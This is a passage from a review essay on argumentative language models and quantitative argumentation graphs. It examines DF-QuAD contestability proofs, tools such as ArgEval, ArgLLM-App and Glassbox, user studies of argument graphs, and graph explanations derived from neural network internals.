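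Unlike Cakar and Kristensson, Leofante and colleagues hold that disputing a model's reasoning requires an explanation that reflects how the model actually reasoned. Anyone can dispute an outcome without an explanation. But if the bank had actually refused the applicant because of her postcode, an appeal about parental leave would be wasted. An ArgLLM computes its verdict from the graph she is disputing, so her appeal at least addresses something that affects the verdict.

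### Two properties and why DF-QuAD has them

Freedman and colleagues turned contestability into two properties that they could prove, both of which depend on whether an argument is *pro* or *con*. An argument is pro if the path of arrows from it to the main claim contains an even number of attacks (including zero), and con if the number is odd. A reply that attacks an attacker of the main claim is therefore pro.

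Here τ(b) is the base score of an argument b, σ(c) is the final strength of the claim c before a user's edit, and σ′(c) is its final strength after the edit.

Base score contestability means that if the user raises b's base score, τ(b), and changes nothing else, the strength of c cannot fall when b is pro (σ′(c) ≥ σ(c)) and cannot rise when b is con (σ′(c) ≤ σ(c)).

Argument relation contestability means that the same two inequalities hold if the user adds a new argument b with one arrow to an existing argument.

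In words, strengthening or adding a point on one side never hurts that side.

The carbon tax debate shows why DF-QuAD behaves this way. The claim started at 0.7 and ended at 0.85 when the reply about returning the money to households was at 0.5. The path from that reply to the claim contains two attacks, so the reply is pro.

Now a user decides the reply deserves a score of 0.7. The argument about costs drops from 0.3 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18. Support now exceeds attack by 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the claim rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.886.

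Other numbers would give the same pattern, because each input in DF-QuAD can affect the result in only one direction. Raising an argument's base score never lowers its final strength. Strengthening an attacker never strengthens its target, and strengthening a supporter never weakens its target. Any effect of a change therefore reverses at each attack on the path to the claim, and returns to its original direction after an even number of attacks. Adding an argument follows the same rule, because it is equivalent to raising the argument's strength from 0, where it has no effect.

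The proof assumes a tree, in which every argument has exactly one path to the claim, but in a real debate an argument can have more than one. The point about revenue supports the emissions claim, but it might also support the argument about costs, since the revenue comes from households and firms. If the graph included both arrows, raising the score for revenue could move the claim in either direction, and the user could not rely on either property.

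### When a successful challenge changes nothing

The inequalities allow a new argument to leave the claim's strength unchanged, which happens when its side already has an argument of strength 1. Suppose that, in the carbon tax graph without the reply, the language model gives the argument about costs a strength of 1. The combined attack is 1, the support is 0.8, and the claim ends at 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.56. A user then adds a new objection, that the tax will drive factories abroad, with a strength of 0.9. The combined attack is now 1 − (1 − 1) × (1 − 0.9), which is still 1, so the claim stays at 0.56.

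People who refute an objection can run into the same problem. If two attacking arguments both have a strength of 1, a user can refute one completely without changing the claim's strength.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, set out DF-QuAD next to its main rivals, which makes the cause easy to see. DF-QuAD combines attackers by multiplying, and a single zero in a product wipes out everything else. The quadratic energy formula adds them up. It takes the total strength of the supporters minus the total strength of the attackers, and calls the result E. With h(x) = x² / (1 + x²), the final strength is then

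**if E ≥ 0: τ + (1 − τ) × h(E)**

**if E < 0: τ − τ × h(−E)**

With costs at 1 and revenue at 0.8, E is −0.2 and the claim ends at about 0.67. The objection about factories lowers E to −1.1 and the claim to about 0.32. On this graph, the claim passes a threshold of 0.5 under DF-QuAD but fails it under quadratic energy.

Freedman and colleagues show that quadratic energy satisfies both properties with strict inequalities, provided the claim is not already at 1. The formula implies a few more exceptions where a base score is exactly 0 or 1. For example, an argument that starts at 0 and faces more attack than support stays at 0 no matter what anyone adds against it. Otherwise every edit has some effect, though the effect may be too small to change the verdict.

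Both versions of the guarantee hold whether or not the edit is justified. In Freedman and colleagues' example, an ArgLLM wrongly judges a claim to be false. The user spots a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true. The same edit would have changed the verdict even if the argument had been sound. Leofante and colleagues expect a system to assess the grounds for a challenge, and nothing in the formula does that.

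Yin and colleagues give each arrow a weight for how much one argument matters to another, and their algorithm adjusts the weights until the claim reaches the strength the user wants. This makes sense for film recommendations, one of the uses they have in mind, because viewers are the authority on how much they care about acting. In a debate, partisans could use the same algorithm to find weights that would make their side win. So far Yin and colleagues have run it only on artificial graphs.

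### Correcting the system instead of the case

Suppose a user makes a sound correction and the verdict changes. The next time the system is given the same question, the language model may produce the same bad argument with the same high score, and someone will have to correct it again. Dejl and colleagues call this correction local, and designed ArgEval, their system for recommending brain tumour treatments, to allow global ones.

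All patients share ArgEval's general graphs, so if a doctor changes an argument's score in one of these graphs, the change affects every future patient to whom that argument applies.

Dejl and colleagues tested this on one imaginary patient, an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. They deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with middling performance. It correctly ranked a short course of radiotherapy first, with a score of 0.99, but it also recommended a longer course and surgery, neither of which was suitable. Each scored 0.51, just high enough to count as a recommendation.

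For the longer course, four arguments in favour outweighed two against. Dejl and colleagues lowered the scores of the four supporters from around 0.9 to 0.75 each, and raised those of the attackers from 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.97 and 0.90. Editing all six moved the treatment's score from about 0.515 to just under 0.5. The effect was small because DF-QuAD had already combined the supporters to more than 0.999 and the attackers to 0.97. Correcting only the supporters, or only the attackers, would have left the treatment's score above 0.5. A doctor who hadn't worked out the numbers might well have made a reasonable correction, seen almost no change and given up.

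The score for surgery needed a different fix. The graph already contained the right objection, that surgeons should not operate where they can't remove the tumour safely, but the language model had not identified the thalamus as such a place. Dejl and colleagues fixed this by rewriting two descriptions in the model's instructions for reading a patient's notes, and the score fell to 0.02.

They then reran all 360 patients. Over the 3,240 combinations of patient and treatment, ArgEval's agreement with the answer key rose from 80.09 to 87.84 per cent, or about 250 more matches. Asking the same language model directly for a score gave 87.75 per cent. The corrected system matched only about three more answers than the plain model, but it ranked the treatments better, scoring 0.978 against 0.958 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering.

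This does address the objection, since edits prompted by one case improved many others. But the test was favourable. The imaginary patients combine a few ages, tumour locations and other characteristics, and 120 of them have a tumour in the thalamus, so a correction for one was bound to help many more. The people who made the corrections had also built the system. And the gain is a single figure for both repairs, one of which edited a language model's instructions rather than an argument.

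A shared graph also spreads bad edits as efficiently as good ones, so it matters who is allowed to edit it. In a hospital that might be a senior oncologist, but it is harder to say who it should be for a graph of a political debate. Debates also lack an obvious equivalent of the clinical guidelines, because each one brings its own arguments. A shared graph might work for a question that recurs in much the same terms, but ArgEval has not been tried on one.

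### Tools that let users argue back

Dejl and colleagues also made ArgLLM-App, a public tool that lets anyone with a web browser make local corrections. The user types in a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and gets back a tree of arguments. Each argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding a supporting or attacking argument. Users can also upload documents for the language model to draw on, or type new information into a chat window, which the system turns into an argument.

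A settings page lets users choose among three formulas, including DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. This is useful for research, but it also lets them change a verdict without disputing any of the reasons, as in the factory example.

Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026), in *Glassbox*, describe a chat system that handles open questions as well as true-or-false claims. It shows an argument map beside each of the model's answers and can draw four kinds of map, including QBAFs. A panel of language models votes on whether each map is valid, complete and readable before the user sees it, and the original model gets a limited number of attempts to repair a map that fails. If the repairs fail, the user still sees the map.

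In their demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept her fourth request that month to review a paper. The first map fails because its two supporting arguments are not connected to the claim. The repaired map rates the case for accepting at 40 per cent. She has more time than the model assumed, so she raises the argument about her capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, and the claim immediately rises to 52 per cent. She submits the edit with a note. The model accepts it, drops an objection that the note answers, and produces a new map with the claim at 63 per cent.

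The jump from 40 to 52 was a calculation, and the further jump to 63 was the language model's response. The model could instead have kept its original map, since Glassbox lets it do so if it justifies the choice. This comes closer than a slider does to what Leofante and colleagues asked for, because the grounds for a challenge can now affect the result. But the contestability properties are formally guaranteed only for the preview, before the user presses the button.

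Nowak and colleagues tested, without the panel of judges, whether drawing maps made the answers worse. The table compares QBAFs with chain of thought on everyday situations (HellaSwag), expert-level multiple-choice questions (HLE) and multi-step reasoning questions (StrategyQA).

| Model | Test | Chain of thought | QBAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | HellaSwag | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | HLE | 20.2% | 19.7% |
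| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | StrategyQA | 84.6% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | HellaSwag | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | HLE | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | StrategyQA | 84.6% | 82.8% |

Five of the six differences are under two points. The exception is DeepSeek on StrategyQA, where scores were about five points lower with the QBAF, a larger drop than chance would usually produce with 682 questions. Nowak and colleagues conclude that maps cause no systematic loss, which is fair for most of these pairings. The figures are less informative about the maps themselves, because Glassbox puts a map next to an answer the model writes, and Nowak and colleagues describe no rule that makes the answer follow from the map's numbers. They present the maps as the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation.

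### Do people find the errors?

The case depends on users, because a graph that anyone can dispute is worth little if people look at it, find it reasonable and move on. An experiment to settle the matter would give some people a verdict with a graph and others the same verdict with a prose explanation, plant errors in both the graph and the prose, and count how many each group finds and fixes.

None of these papers reports such an experiment. Freedman and colleagues say they plan to evaluate ArgLLMs with people. The ArgEval paper leaves user studies to future work, and the ArgLLM-App paper contains none. Leofante and colleagues cite a study by Yurrita and colleagues as evidence that contestability affects how fair people think a system is, but a system can seem fairer without anyone catching a mistake in it.

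The closest controlled evidence comes from a study of a different question, whether people's ratings of argument strength obey rules that theorists have proposed for formulas that calculate it. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) asked master's students in Belgrade to rate the strength of each argument in sets of two to four short arguments. The researchers randomly assigned 57 students to see the text with a graph of the attacks between arguments and 41 to see only the text.

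Under one of these rules, anonymity, only the shape of the graph should matter. In one task, two historians disagree about the nationality of a painter's only wife, and both contradict Roger, who says the painter had several wives. In another, two detectives disagree about a murder weapon, and both contradict a son who says his mother is innocent. The two graphs have the same shape, so the ratings should follow the same pattern. Across five such pairs, 7 to 49 per cent of the text-only group rated consistently, compared with 49 to 74 per cent of the group with graphs.

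These large effects suggest that a graph helps people see the structure of a dispute. It is much less clear whether a graph would help them catch a faulty system. Vesic and colleagues drew the graphs themselves and took care to get them right. Readers who follow the graph more closely will do better when it is correct, but may do worse when a network has drawn a wrong arrow. Following Anonymity even means setting aside what the arguments say, which people would need to consider to notice the mistake.

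In a follow-up study, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, Teovanović, Vesic and Yun (2026) again found that graphs improved compliance, but the effect did not extend to the new rules they added. One of these was simple reinstatement, which concerns arguments that someone has defended by attacking their attacker, so the result is discouraging for systems built on the idea of defence. A short tutorial helped with several of the rules, and drawing a graph helped people who were not shown one. People may get more from drawing a graph than from looking at one, but automatic systems do the drawing for them.

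Other research examines whether the formulas match human judgement. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019) compared people's assessments of twelve sets of arguments with six ways of deciding which arguments to accept. Dung's cautious grounded approach was one of the two best predictors. The result is encouraging for argumentation in general, but it does not test DF-QuAD, because none of the six methods uses base scores.

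Only one of these studies, *text vs graphs in argument analysis* (2021), used political debates. Twenty people analysed debates with both a text editor and a graph editor. The researchers had noted little evidence that graphs are better, and they found trade-offs between the two but no clear winner. The participants were also making their own analyses rather than checking a machine's.

Education research is more favourable. Nowak and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Lin and colleagues, on argument visualisation tools in higher education, as evidence that argument maps improve critical thinking. But that analysis concerns student achievement. Students working through a map for a course have time, a teacher and a reason to care, all of which someone glancing at an automatic verdict on a debate may lack.

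Nowak and colleagues plan to study whether maps help people detect planted errors. The study should also include some correct verdicts, to show how often people use the sliders to change a right answer to a wrong one.

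## The case that the unexplained judgement only moves to an earlier step

A sceptic can accept that the graph determines the verdict and that users can edit it, and still object that the formula does none of the judging. In the carbon tax debate, DF-QuAD only multiplies and subtracts. A neural network has already classified the point about costs as an attack on the claim about emissions, scored it 0.6, and scored the point about revenue 0.8. These are the decisions the two parties would dispute. A conservative who asks why the greens came out ahead can see from the graph that the support scored higher than the attack, but not why it scored higher. A language model asked directly who won gives one unexplained judgement, and on the sceptic's view the graph replaces it with several smaller unexplained judgements and some arithmetic.

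People who build such systems concede much of this. Nowak and colleagues, for example, describe Glassbox's maps as stated reasoning, not internal computation. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) note that systems such as ArgLLMs compute verdicts from graphs whose base scores and arrow labels nobody checks. They add that applying a formula in this way infers a verdict from the graph without verifying the graph itself.

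Researchers do check the scores to some extent. Freedman and colleagues judge them by whether they lead to the right verdicts over hundreds of claims. Glassbox has a panel of language models vote on each map, and one of the criteria is how well calibrated its numbers are. But a good average over 500 claims doesn't show that the particular 0.6 in front of a user is right. The panel's votes are also judgements by neural networks, and Nowak and colleagues have not yet compared them with human ratings.

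### How much one label or one score can decide

A single early decision can outweigh everything after it. Suppose the network labels the point about revenue as an attack on the emissions claim instead of a support, perhaps because it mentions the money the tax raises. The combined attack becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, there is no support, and the claim ends at 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.92 = 0.056 instead of 0.76. The formula is applied correctly in both cases. A reader would probably catch this mistake, because the argument and its arrow are both visible and plainly don't match, but a wrong score is harder to catch.

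Scores matter most in the simplest ArgLLM, which has one argument on each side and a claim that starts at a neutral 0.5. The verdict then depends only on which argument has the higher score. Ng and colleagues point out that in the original ArgLLM, the same model wrote both arguments and scored them.

The choice of DF-QuAD makes no difference here, since any formula that treats the two sides alike would give the same verdict. Consistent with this, when Freedman and colleagues replaced DF-QuAD with quadratic energy, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places in all 22 combinations of model and dataset.

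The two numbers are also somewhat unstable. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, the Imperial group had a language model score several rewordings of the same argument, and the scores had an average variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. The scores of the two arguments about Kepler's works were only 0.15 apart. The models were different, so the comparison is rough, but rewording two arguments without changing their meaning could plausibly close a gap of that size.

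### When the claim has a score of its own

When the model also scores the claim, one side gets a head start, and DF-QuAD's formula shows how large it is.

Let τ be the claim's base score, and suppose it is above 0.5, so that the verdict would be "true" if there were no arguments at all. To reverse it, the combined attack a has to exceed the combined support s by enough to bring the claim down to 0.5:

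**τ − τ × (a − s) ≤ 0.5**

Dividing by τ and rearranging gives

**a − s ≥ 1 − 0.5/τ**

For a claim that starts at 0.9, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. A claim that starts below 0.5 needs support to outweigh attack before it can rise above 0.5, and the same steps give s − a > 1 − 0.5/(1 − τ). Raising a claim from 0.1 to above 0.5 therefore takes the same margin as lowering one from 0.9 to below 0.5.

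| Claim's base score | Lead the other side needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any lead |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.50 |

The last row is some evidence for the supporters' view. Even when the model is certain of a claim, a lead of about a half overturns it, so in principle the arguments can always change the result.

Such a lead is hard to get, though, because neither side's combined strength can exceed 1. If the support has strength s, the attack can lead by at most 1 − s, so direct attacks cannot overturn a claim whose support is stronger than 0.5/τ. For a claim that starts at 0.9, a single supporting argument with a strength of 0.56 is enough to preserve the verdict against any number of direct objections.

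The Kepler example is a case of this. The claim's score started at about 0.71, so the verdict was "true" before the formula counted either argument, and the two arguments together only moved the score to 0.75. If a user had raised the attacking argument's strength to the maximum of 1, the claim would have ended at about 0.60, which is still "true". To get "false", the user would instead have had to cut either the supporting argument's strength from 0.85 to about 0.4 or the claim's own starting score to about 0.4.

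The claim's score is also the point where the ArgLLM's result diverged from the model's direct answer. The model rated the claim at about 71 per cent, although it had answered "false" when asked directly.

For debate analysis, a score for the claim is even harder to defend, because the network would be scoring the motion before anyone had spoken. Human debate judges are supposed to set aside their prior opinions of the motion. A neutral starting score of 0.5 seems the only fair choice, but it reduces accuracy, at least on factual claims.

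### What the published accuracies suggest

Freedman and colleagues tested both versions on the same claims, along with a simpler method that uses no arguments. This method prompts the model for its confidence in the claim, in almost exactly the words used to produce the claim's base score, and labels the claim true if the figure is above 50 per cent. It shows how well the claim's score performs without a graph. The table gives three of their results, with the ArgLLMs at depth 1.

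| Model and claims | ArgLLM, neutral claim | ArgLLM, claim scored by the model | Claim's score alone | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, StrategyClaim | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With GPT-3.5-turbo, an ArgLLM that relied solely on its two arguments did only slightly better than chance. Letting the model score the claim as well added 14 points, so the system performed exactly as well as the claim's score did without any arguments. GPT-4o performed better overall but showed much the same pattern.

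These two cases are fairly typical. Across all 22 pairings, scoring the claim raised accuracy over the neutral start by almost six points on average, with gains in 21 of them. Adding the two arguments to the claim's score then changed accuracy by about a third of a point on average. Accuracy rose in ten pairings, fell in six and stayed the same in six.

Mixtral's result on TruthfulClaim is evidence against this case. The ArgLLM beat both the claim's score and the direct question by four points, so the arguments seem to have contributed something. This was the largest gain in 22 comparisons, and chance alone could produce one gap of that size among so many. Mistral lost just as much on medical claims. But in Freedman and colleagues' pilot on 200 other claims from the same collection, the arguments raised Mixtral's accuracy from 0.745 to 0.795. They used the pilot to choose their prompts, so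 its result slightly favours the method. Even so, similar gains on two separate sets of claims make it likely that the arguments helped Mixtral with popular misconceptions.

In a second experiment, the claim's score matters even more. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, the Imperial group tried other ways of scoring the arguments. One of them has the model produce ten responses, groups these by meaning, and treats a wide spread of meanings as low confidence. With Gemma 2 on TruthfulClaim, argument scores from this method were nearly useless, and a depth-1 ArgLLM with a neutral claim was right 51.6 per cent of the time. When the model also scored the claim in the ordinary way, accuracy rose to 74.6 per cent. Scoring the arguments in the ordinary way too gave 73.2 per cent, so the quality of Gemma 2's argument scores made almost no difference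 once it had scored the claim.

The argument scores did matter for GPT-4o mini. With another poor method of scoring arguments, its accuracy was 0.512 when the claim started at a neutral score and 0.722 when the claim was scored, well below the 0.816 it reached with ordinary argument scores. Bad argument scores can evidently make the result worse even when the claim's own score is good.

On the simplest reading, when the model scores the claim, most of an ArgLLM's accuracy comes from a number that no argument in the graph explains, but the figures don't prove this. GPT-3.5-turbo was right on 70 per cent of StrategyClaim both with and without the arguments. That would happen if the arguments never changed a verdict, but also if they corrected a hundred of the 500 claims and turned another hundred from right to wrong. Counting how often the arguments pushed a claim across the threshold would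 settle the question.

The low figures for claims that start at a neutral 0.5 do not show that arguments are poor evidence in general, because those claims had only one short argument on each side, written by a small model from 2024. ArgRAG also starts every claim at 0.5 but uses passages written by people, and it did better than asking its model directly. It is also reasonable to start from a prior opinion, as a doctor does when considering how common a disease is before interpreting a test result. But the doctor can say where that figure came from, while the model's prior opinion can't be traced to a source in the same way.

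### Smaller judgements, in plain view

Supporters can answer that these numbers are at least visible, since Dejl and colleagues' ArgLLM-App displays the base score of every argument, including the claim's. Anyone who distrusts the claim's score can work out what the verdict would have been if the claim had started at 0.5, and anyone who reads the derivation above can see when a score has made the arguments irrelevant. A chain of thought doesn't allow this check, because a prior opinion could influence it without appearing as a number. Glassbox gives users less control than ArgLLM-App, however, because it lets them edit the arguments but locks the claim.

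A user may not need to change the scores. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose descriptions of an organisation's data and people review the arguments behind each proposal. If a reviewer rejects an argument, the program removes it and recalculates. In this system, an argument that nothing supports or attacks ends up with a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score, so deleting it can have a larger effect than adjusting that score. A reviewer who knows that an argument is false can remove it without needing to know why the agent scored it as it did.

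The same system shows how arbitrary the numbers can be. In the published implementation, the agent that writes an argument also assigns its base score, while any argument that a human reviewer adds gets a fixed 0.85. An argument that the agent scores at zero still ends with a strength of 0.50 if nothing supports or attacks it. Someone who knows the formula can see all of this, but it would be hard to guess from the graph.

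The stronger reply is that a partly opaque system may still be better than a wholly opaque one. If a language model outputs only the verdict that the greens won, the conservatives have nothing to check. If it produces a graph, they can check whether their best point is there, whether it is linked to the right argument and whether anyone answered it, all without understanding the network. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* claims only "procedural faithfulness by construction", and the sceptic's argument doesn't undermine that claim.

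That reply seems right when the mistake is something a person can check, such as a missing argument, a false statement or a misplaced arrow. It is much weaker when the verdict depends on the scores, because there is no agreed standard for what a score should be. An analyst who values a company has to guess its future growth, but a critic can compare the guess with past growth. There is nothing comparable for an argument's strength, so users can change a score of 0.6 they dislike, but would struggle to show that it was wrong.

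Designers can at least take the claim's score out of the calculation. The Imperial group's system with a trained scorer, from the same paper, fixes it at 0.5. The main test used equal numbers of true, false and uncertain claims, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers changed only the arguments' scores, keeping the arguments and arrows the same. The system was right on 55.5 per cent of claims with every argument at 0.5, 58.5 per cent with scores from an ordinary prompt, and 67.7 per cent with the best trained scorer. Asking the untrained model directly gave 63.5 per cent.

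The first of these figures is encouraging for supporters. When all the scores are equal, the verdict depends only on the number of arguments on each side, and that alone did far better than guessing. A sceptic would reply that the model also chose that number, since its prompt asked for as many arguments as it thought correct, and a model may well generate more arguments for a claim it would classify as true.

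The last figure is less encouraging because the scorer with the best verdicts was worse than the ordinary prompt at ranking sets of four arguments by quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the intended order, it scored 0.709 and the ordinary prompt scored 0.878. Training the scorer on rankings and rewordings as well raised its score to 0.921, but its verdicts fell back to 58.4 per cent. On a second test, which used real-world claims, the two trained scorers did about equally well, so better verdicts don't always mean less sensible scores.

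The researchers suggest that noise in their synthetic data may partly explain the poor ranking. Another possible explanation is that the scorer, which receives the claim along with each argument, learned to recognise true claims and set the scores to match. Each argument's score would then partly reflect the scorer's judgement of the claim, and the unexplained judgement would have moved again, from the claim's score to the arguments' scores.

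### What a visible number leaves out

Readers can see an argument's score without seeing the reason for it. Suppose the greens' speaker is cautious and says that, as far as anyone can tell, some of the revenue could probably go into renewable energy. The network gives her point 0.5, though it would have given a confident speaker 0.8 for it. The system then shortens the point on the graph to "Revenue can fund renewable energy", which leaves out her hedging. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and the argument about costs is still at 0.6, the claim ends at 0.45 and the greens lose. With a score of 0.8 for her point, the claim would have ended at 0.6 and the greens would have won.

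Anyone looking at the graph would see a reasonable argument with a middling score. The speaker's manner decided the result, but the graph doesn't show it, and no one would think to look for it. A user could move the slider to 0.8, but nothing on the screen suggests doing so.

The example is invented, but language models do respond to style in this way. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, took 504 papers submitted to an AI conference and had a language model rewrite each one in a confident style and a hedged style, with instructions not to change the content. The hedged versions had about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, and the confident ones had fewer than one. Six language models then reviewed the papers, one version at a time.

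All six models scored the confident version above the hedged one more often than the reverse. The effect was weakest for Gemini 3.5 Flash and strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0 per cent of the papers and only the hedged version of 2.8 per cent. Reviews of the confident versions were also more favourable about the papers' methods, although the methods were meant to be the same in both versions. Whether the English sounded native made little difference.

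This evidence concerns whole papers, and nobody seems to have run the same test on single arguments in a debate, though a model that marks down a hedged paper probably tends to mark down a hedged speech too. The hedging may also have altered the content slightly, since an automatic check of factual consistency gave the hedged versions 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Much of that gap closed when Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed the hedges and boosters before running the check, so most of the content seems to have survived.

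In the debate system that Alfano and colleagues built, wording affects the scores by design, and their equations imply that the adjustment for predictable wording can be very large. They rescale predictability within each debate, so that the least predictable argument always gets 0 and the most predictable always gets 1. The base score is then

**rating × (1 + predictability − average predictability)**

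with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. If the average is 0.5, an argument that the language model rated at 0.8 ends up with a base score of 0.4 if its wording was the least predictable in the debate, and 1 if it was the most predictable. Because of the rescaling, this happens even when the differences in wording are slight. One speaker's score can also change because someone else used an unusual turn of phrase.

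The cause is at least known here, because Alfano and colleagues published the equations. They could display the rating and the adjustment separately, and a user could then object to the adjustment. The rating itself can't be broken down this way, and neither can any score that comes straight from a prompt. Such a score may include a penalty for hedging, but no one can display the penalty because no one wrote it down.

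A penalty for hedging would be worth disputing. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) compared short debate arguments that crowds had rated for quality with posts on an internet forum where people say which reply changed their mind. Hedging had contrasting effects on rated quality and on persuasion, so there is no simple answer to whether it weakens an argument. A speaker who learned that she had lost marks for saying "probably" could reply that she was being accurate. If she saw only a score of 0.5, she would not know about the penalty.

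## The case for building the graph from the network's internal states

The speaker who lost marks for saying "probably" could ask the language model why it scored her argument 0.5. If her hedging did lower the score, it did so through the network's internal computations, and the reasons the model writes might not mention it. Some researchers conclude that an explanation of a model has to come from its internal components, because anything the model writes about itself is another output that needs explaining.

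These researchers still draw argument graphs, but their arguments are parts of the network instead of sentences. Francesca Toni co-authored both the ArgLLM work and three systems that take this approach, so the two groups are not rival camps.

### Filters as arguments

In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) objected to explanations they call "flat". LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, score how far each input pushed the output up or down, but leave out the steps in between. To show those steps, Albini and colleagues treated neurons, or groups of neurons, as arguments.

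One of Albini and colleagues' networks sorts news articles into four topics. It reads up to 150 words and passes them through 20 filters, each responding to certain phrases of two to four words. The graph has the same layers as the network, with words supporting or attacking filters, and filters supporting or attacking the chosen topic. The strengths come from an existing technique called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and shares out the credit for it backwards through the network. Positive credit produces a support arrow and negative credit an attack arrow.

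A filter is only a set of numbers, so they pair each one with a word cloud of the training phrases that activate it most. Rago reproduces an example in which a filter for mostly military terms attacks the classification of an article as business news. The hedging speaker needs something close to this. If a network of this kind scored her argument and had a filter for "perhaps" and "probably", that filter could appear as an attacker with those words in its cloud.

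Albini and colleagues tested their explanations on 72 people recruited online. In over 97 per cent of answers, participants matched a word cloud to a topic that its filter strongly supported. On the harder task of picking which of four phrases fitted a filter's cloud, they were right 65.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The study used only articles that the network had classified correctly or with high confidence, so the results may overstate how well the method works. Participants also saw only a small part of each graph. One graph for a news article had 73 arguments, and one for an image classifier had 1,472,224.

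Albini and colleagues began with Jacovi and Goldberg's test of faithfulness, which requires similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. They think this test is flawed because a network can reach the same output through different computations. To show this, they made small changes to inputs, for instance by translating a text into French and back, and kept the cases where the output barely changed. The network's internal values still differed by 19 to 41 per cent on average. They proposed "deep-fidelity", which requires similar explanations only when the internal values are similar too. Adding that condition reduced the differences between explanations by 32 to 56 per cent.

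The criticism of the older test is sound, but the new test is easy to pass. Albini and colleagues calculate the strengths in the graph from the network's internal values and weights, so similar values should almost automatically produce similar strengths. A graph could pass the test and still give a poor account of which filters mattered.

### SpArX and the price of a readable graph

The multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network, allows an exact translation. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the signals from the previous layer by the weights on its connections, adds them up with a fixed bias, and passes the total through a function that usually limits or reshapes it. Nico Potyka showed in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Gradual Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) how to treat this calculation as a gradual semantics on a QBAF with weighted arrows.

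Suppose a neuron receives a signal of 0.8 through a weight of 2 and a signal of 0.5 through a weight of −1, and has a bias of −0.1. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, which the commonly used logistic function turns into 0.73. In the graph, the neuron is an argument with one supporter and one attacker. Its base score is 0.48, the logistic function of the bias alone, and its final strength is 0.73. The attack arrow represents a real feature of the network, a connection whose negative weight lowers the neuron's value.

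A graph of this kind is completely faithful to the model but just as hard to read, because every neuron becomes an argument and every connection an arrow. In *SpArX* (2023), Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni therefore shrink the network first by merging each cluster of neurons that respond alike into a single neuron. They then translate the smaller network into a graph, so each argument in the hidden layers represents a cluster.

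The smaller network is a surrogate, and Ayoobi and colleagues point out that a surrogate can reproduce a network's outputs without being faithful to its mechanics. They therefore measure two kinds of error:

- *Input-output unfaithfulness* compares the outputs of the two networks on each example, squares the differences and adds them up.
- *Structural unfaithfulness* does the same for the hidden layers, comparing each original neuron with the cluster that replaced it.

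If two neurons have values of 0.9 and 0.1, and their cluster has a value of 0.5, the structural error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, even if the original and clustered networks give identical outputs. According to Rago, SpArX was more faithful than the methods it was compared with.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, later found that errors from this merging build up in deeper networks when SpArX compresses all the layers at once. They compressed one layer at a time instead, so that each step could correct for the last. In a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to diagnose breast cancer, this reduced the output error by about a fifth but the structural error (the distortion inside the network) by only about 6 per cent.

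Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, checked whether the most influential parts of the full graph remained so after compression. With moderate compression, around 70 per cent of the top ten arguments stayed in the top ten. For individual attacks and supports, the figure was generally around 30 per cent, in networks with no more than two hidden layers of ten neurons each. This loss is serious because the attacks and supports are supposed to show the reasoning. Someone reading the compressed graph would have a fair idea of which clusters mattered but a poor idea of how they affected one another.

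All of these networks are far smaller than a language model, and the exact translation does not cover the transformers that language models use. Anyone building a graph of a language model's internal states therefore has to make more of the decisions themselves.

### How Latent Debate builds its graph

In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) made those decisions for language models that judge whether a claim is true or false. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer updates. Chen and colleagues treated each hidden state as an argument.

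The graph covers only the last five or six tokens of the prompt, which include the end of the claim and the words asking for a true-or-false answer. By that point the model has processed the whole claim. The graph leaves out the final layer because that layer produces the answer directly. Llama-8B, one of the three models used, has 32 layers, so six tokens give 6 × 31 = 186 arguments.

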